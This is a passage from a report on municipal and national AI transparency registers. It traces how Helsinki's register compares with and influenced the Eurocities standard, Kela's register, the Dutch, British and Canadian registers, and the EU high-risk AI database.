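*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a small Dutch study, examined what happens when capable outsiders work through a single register entry. The entry was for Avola, a tool that helps municipal caseworkers decide whether people are eligible for welfare benefits by applying written legal rules to each applicant's case. The caseworker makes the final decision. The city, which the researchers do not name, lists Avola as high risk. Cath and Jansen had thought registers were unlikely ever to include the most sensitive uses of AI, so this entry counts against their prediction, at least for one city.

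Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops. They received a draft map of Avola and the people and institutions around it, based mainly on the register, and marked what was missing or unclear.

The register raised more questions than it answered for the outsiders. In the entry, the city said it had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but not who had carried out the assessments or what the results were. The civil society staff asked when the assessments had taken place, whether they still applied to the current version, and how the city dealt with complaints. The ombudsman's staff cared more about how the system affected people, and one of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

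The municipality gave the researchers access to the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but the answers about accuracy were poor. In response to a question about how the city measured errors, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The published "yes" was accurate, but it could easily have led readers to trust the assessment more than it deserved.

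The researchers used the maps to work out how Avola might cause harm. In one scenario, a caseworker trusts a recommendation based on outdated records and wrongly denies someone benefits. The person complains, but the city handles the complaint as an isolated case and misses a wider pattern. These failures are hypothetical, but they point to information an entry would need, such as error rates and what happens to complaints.

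The study had eight participants and covered one system, so it cannot show how useful registers are in general. That system was a welfare tool, which raises harder questions than anything on Helsinki's list. Still, the parking chatbot's entry has a similar gap, since it leaves out the results of the city's own quality measures.

Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for a German national AI register into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms. One covers AI in public administration, while the other mainly presents research and industry projects. They used only what an outsider could see, and rated each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or impossible to assess.

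Both platforms only partly met the goals. The public administration platform had fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed. Neither platform let people comment on individual entries. The overall scores call for some caution because all items counted equally, so a missing logo lowered a score as much as a missing account of the effects on fundamental rights.

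Peljto and colleagues did not audit Helsinki's register, which has a different purpose from either platform. The register would probably do better on some of their items, since its full entries name a contact and discuss risks. It would do badly on the requirement to date and store successive versions, because entries such as the parking chatbot's have no dates.

### Do people know where public services use AI?

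In September 2025, Sitra and the technology consultancy Reaktor held an online discussion about AI in Finnish public services. Participants voted on statements and could propose their own. Sitra's *Summary*, published in 2026, reports that 6,429 people took part and cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements.

Of the 2,327 people who voted on the statement that they did not need to know whether a human or a machine had made a decision about them, 88% disagreed. Of the 2,142 who voted on a related statement, 96% wanted the right to know what data AI had collected about them. Sitra found that participants repeatedly said they did not know what AI was used for, what was allowed or what rights they had.

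The percentages cannot be generalised to all Finns. Sitra did not try to recruit a representative sample, many participants were highly educated, and more than a thousand cast only one vote. The organisers also left "AI" largely undefined, so some people may have been thinking of language models and others of public-sector IT in general. These problems matter less for the finding that many people lacked basic information, particularly as the participants were interested enough in AI to join a discussion about it.

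The discussion does not show whether Helsinki's register had reached people after five years, because it was national and Sitra does not mention the register or report separate results for Helsinki. Figures on visits and feedback would be more direct evidence, but neither Floridi nor Cath and Jansen provide any.

Participants wanted broader information about public-sector AI, which a register can provide. They also wanted clear notices within services and decisions that involve AI. Helsinki's main website has such a notice beside its search box, with a link to the register.

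## Which later registers and standards drew on it

Several governments have published registers or standards since 2020. Helsinki's register was early, but the evidence that later ones drew on it varies a great deal. In one case the designers wrote that they had built on Helsinki's register. In others, officials only mentioned it as an example, or the later register just looks similar. Similarity alone proves little, because almost any list of AI systems will give their names, purposes and owners.

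### The Eurocities standard

The clearest case of borrowing is the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, an open data schema for city registers published through the Eurocities network in January 2023. Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia developed it "based on the example set by Amsterdam and Helsinki", according to Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The nine in the title apparently include Amsterdam and Helsinki. The other seven spent about half a year on the schema and discussed what had gone well in Amsterdam and Helsinki and what pitfalls those cities had met, Eurocities reported the same day.

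Eurocities also drew on Helsinki's wording. Its *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), the slides for a March 2023 workshop, describes a register as a "standardized, searchable and archivable way" to document decisions about an algorithm until an organisation dismantles it. This description closely follows the aim of the 2020 white paper that Rautio co-wrote for Helsinki.

The slides divide the fields into six groups, one of them for metadata. Here is how the other five compare with the white paper's eight aspects:

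| Group | Fields with a counterpart in the white paper's aspects | More specific or new fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Responsible organisation, department, contact | Name, short description |
| Use case | Goals, impact, risks | Decision-making process, risk category |
| Data | Source data, training data, bias | Data protection impact assessment |
| Algorithm | Type, methods and models | Considered alternatives |
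| Oversight | Human intervention | Performance monitoring, objection procedure |

The objection procedure is probably the most useful addition for residents. Helsinki's parking entry explains how to contest a fine, but only because someone thought to mention it under risks. A separate field would prompt every department to explain how to object. The "Considered alternatives" field comes close to Cath and Jansen's question of whether a city needs AI at all, but it is in the group of fields about the algorithm, so a city could fill it in by naming another model it had considered.

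The cities' schema probably had sources besides Helsinki and Amsterdam. The British government had published a standard with the same name in November 2021. *Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, a description of the cities' schema by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, refers to information in a "complete, open, understandable, easily-accessible, and free format". The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* uses the same words in its definition of algorithmic transparency. CIDOB may have added the phrase itself, but the phrase and the shared name together suggest that the cities had read the British standard.

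Amsterdam also seems to have been more involved than Helsinki. The project timetable in the slides includes a session with Amsterdam on working with algorithm registers but none with Helsinki, and CIDOB lists Amsterdam, but not Helsinki, among the collaborators.

It is unclear whether any of the seven cities now runs a register that uses the standard, because the sources describe only plans. Eurocities expected all of them to start publishing soon. In *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), the Ajuntament de Barcelona announced that the model would come into operation in 2023. Brussels had not begun to build a register, and its innovation officer, Tanguy De Lestre, would not commit to one. "It might be an algorithm register, it might be something else," he said in Wray's *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (2023).

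A free schema saves a city some design work, but finding the algorithms is harder. Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the City of Amsterdam, said that filling the register was "the real hard part" (Wray, 2022, *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*). Staff had to track down rules buried in existing software and then explain them properly, which took a lot of time.

Helsinki has not visibly adopted the standard it helped inspire. Its full entries still use the five headings from its own design and have no separate field for a risk category or an objection procedure. In December 2022, its chief digital officer, Mikko Rusama, told Wray that the city's work on data ethics included its own metadata model for describing algorithms. A month later, Rautio told Eurocities that it would be best if all levels of government could explain their AI "the same way everywhere".

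### Kela's register

Kela, a partner in the 2019 project, opened a register in February 2026. It has eight short descriptions. One covers chatbots for customers, two cover assistants for staff, and five cover tools that transcribe calls, analyse feedback, translate documents, prepare attachments for benefit specialists and monitor Kela's networks. Kela says the register covers all its AI systems "in production use", which leaves out trials.

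Kela lists the kind of staff tools that are missing from Helsinki's register, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which Helsinki has also tried out, and Digiapuri. Digiapuri answers employees' questions about Microsoft programs and resembles the internal IT assistant that IBM described in Helsinki. Some of Kela's tools are also more closely tied to decisions about individuals than a parking chatbot is. For example, specialists use machine translation, mainly in international matters and debt recovery, and a person must check the translation before anyone relies on it in a decision.

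However, Kela explains much less about each system. Its entries are a few paragraphs of text, with no fixed fields for datasets, discrimination or risks and no named contact. Kela writes that every AI system goes through a data protection and information security assessment before use, and an ethical assessment if needed, but the register does not include the results. Residents can therefore learn about more kinds of AI from Kela's register, but they have less information if they want to question a particular system. As in Helsinki, they cannot check whether the list is complete.

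Neither Kela's register nor the press release announcing it mentions Helsinki or the 2019 project. Kela may well have used what it learned from that project, but more than six years had passed, and the register's free-form descriptions do not look like the common information model the partners had promised.

In the press release, Kela links the register to its principles for responsible AI, which it updated in autumn 2025 to meet the EU AI Act. One of them commits Kela to keeping a public list of its AI solutions. Kela wants to use AI as much as possible by 2035, including in decisions on benefits, so its register may eventually have to explain much more complex systems. Kela shares a history with Helsinki and has produced a similar register, but so far there is no documented borrowing.

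### The Dutch national register

The Dutch national Algorithm Register grew out of Amsterdam's work rather than Helsinki's. When the Dutch House of Representatives called for a national register, the Ministry of the Interior involved Amsterdam from the start because of its experience. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the ministry, called that experience and the city's internal work on responsible algorithms "important inspiration", according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website. On 1 January 2025, Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one, partly to save management costs.

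The article mentions Helsinki only once, as the city that opened a register with Amsterdam, and wrongly dates the launch to 2019. Helsinki may still have contributed indirectly, since the two cities developed their registers together, but no Dutch official quoted in the article credits Helsinki with any part of the national design.

By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms, and the ministry wanted to reach 1,600 that year. Das and Guha (2026) searched for registers in June and July and worked with 1,507 Dutch records in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

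Digital Government describes "participating" organisations and a target, and cites no law that obliges public bodies to register. Low participation by municipalities also suggests that nobody was enforcing a general duty to do so. The ministry has asked the government's audit service to investigate how consistently organisations fill in their entries.

Amsterdam's descriptions now follow the national format, Publication Standard 1.0, rather than the Eurocities schema. The Dutch government's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page shows when each description last changed, whether the system is in use and which impact assessments the city has done. Showing the date of the last change would solve an obvious problem with Helsinki's parking entry.

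### Britain and Canada

British officials knew about Helsinki's register when they wrote their own standard. Whittaker's *The UK's National Data Strategy* explains that in 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Open Data Institute and three other organisations recommended public registers of algorithmic decision-making to the government and pointed to Amsterdam and Helsinki. The government published the first version of its standard a year later. Its announcement, the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021), named the two cities among a few "pioneering" governments, alongside New York, France and the Netherlands.

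The same office gave a different origin for the standard's contents. It held workshops with officials and outside experts, then commissioned a study in which 36 members of the public discussed algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment over three weeks. In the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*, an official who worked on the standard wrote that it was "based directly on these engagement exercises".

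Tier 1 of the standard is a short explanation for the general public, and tier 2 gives details for experts. Helsinki's entries have a similar split, but the British officials attribute the two tiers to a recommendation from their public study. Helsinki was an acknowledged precedent for the general idea, but there is no documented link between its fields and the standard's.

The British standard has since gone further than Helsinki's register by becoming mandatory, in 2025, for central government departments and many associated public bodies. The government had published 125 records by the time *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also reports that Estonia translated and piloted the standard. According to the British government's entry in the OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the Helsinki-based food delivery company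 Wolt took inspiration from it too.

The connection with Canada is weaker. On 28 November 2025, the federal government released a first version of its register, which lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents it as part of the government's AI strategy and does not mention Helsinki. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, compares it with Dutch, British, Norwegian, French and American examples, but not with Helsinki's.

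Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, write that Amsterdam and Helsinki inspired calls for disclosure elsewhere, including registers run by Canadian municipalities and organisations. They mention this only in passing in their literature review and do not trace Canada's federal register to either city. Wray reported in 2022 that Toronto planned to follow the two cities' example, so some influence on Canadian cities is at least plausible.

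The contents of Canada's register do not suggest that it copied Helsinki's either. Each Canadian entry covers details including the system's users, supplier, data sources and use of personal information. Scassa proposed adding whether and when a human oversees the system, which Helsinki's full entries already cover. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems on Canada's register were for internal use, whereas nearly every system on Helsinki's interacts with the public. Canada also states that it leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, which is a clearer rule than Helsinki has given.

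The Canadian version was meant as a draft. The government consulted the public from January to March 2026 and planned to report the results in the autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

Helsinki will be legally required to register in the EU database if it uses the kinds of AI the database covers. The European Commission's *Article 49*, the current text of the AI Act's registration rule, requires a provider (usually the company that develops or sells the system) to register itself and its high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service. A public authority must register its own use of the system before that use begins, but private users don't have to.

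The database covers the systems in Annex III of the act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and access to public benefits. But systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The public will therefore be unable to look up some of the uses that most worried Cath and Jansen.

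The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

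Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, which sets out the duty to register, is in section 5, so on a literal reading the delay does not cover it. But section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and a duty to register those systems can hardly work before these rules apply. December 2027 is therefore the most sensible date to plan for, though the text is open to some dispute.

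Helsinki's chatbots would almost certainly stay out of the database, since they do not decide what anyone receives. Hester would probably stay out even if its health advice made it a medical device. Medical devices become high-risk by a route other than Annex III, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database confirms that only Annex III systems need to register.

The assistant that Helsinki tried out to assess elderly people's care needs is more likely to require registration. If the city used it regularly and it influenced who received care, the city might have to register that use. If the provider concluded that the assistant fell under an exemption for less risky Annex III systems, the provider would still have to register it, but the city would not have to register its use. Residents could then find the product in the database without learning that Helsinki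 used it.

On a test version of the site, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". This overstates its scope, because most AI systems are not high-risk. The Commission does not credit Helsinki with the idea, and the two lists would hardly overlap.

### Have registers become more alike?

If early registers had served as templates, later ones might be expected to include similar questions. Das and Guha's study offers a partial test, using 8,368 records from national registers and international collections covering 72 countries. The researchers sorted the registers' questions into 23 comparable fields and checked which registers had each field.

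Every register gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most had a description and the stage of development. Far fewer had fields that would help someone challenge a system. Only the United States had a field for appeals, only the Netherlands and the United States had one for risks, and only France and the Netherlands had one for the legal basis.

The figure for risks may be too low, because Das and Guha do not count Britain, whose template has a field for risks and how the organisation reduces them. They may have worked from a summary table of the British records rather than the full documents.

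A field is also of little use if officials leave it empty. The American inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but on average officials filled in each field for only about 55% of records. Argentina's records were complete, but they had only five fields.

To compare two registers, the researchers divided the number of fields found in both by the number found in either. The average was 0.53, meaning that a typical pair shared about half their combined fields. Pairs that opened within two years of each other averaged 0.540, against 0.504 for those further apart. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the opening dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time (p = 0.184). The study therefore found no significant evidence that registers from the same period were more alike, and no clear grouping by region.

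This does not rule out borrowing. Das and Guha point out that governments can adopt the idea of a register and adapt it to local needs, and that similar fields cannot prove that one government copied another. They also tested whether registers of a similar age are alike, not whether later ones resemble Helsinki's.

The researchers left out standalone city registers, including Helsinki's. Their study therefore cannot measure how much Helsinki influenced other cities, where the best evidence of borrowing is.
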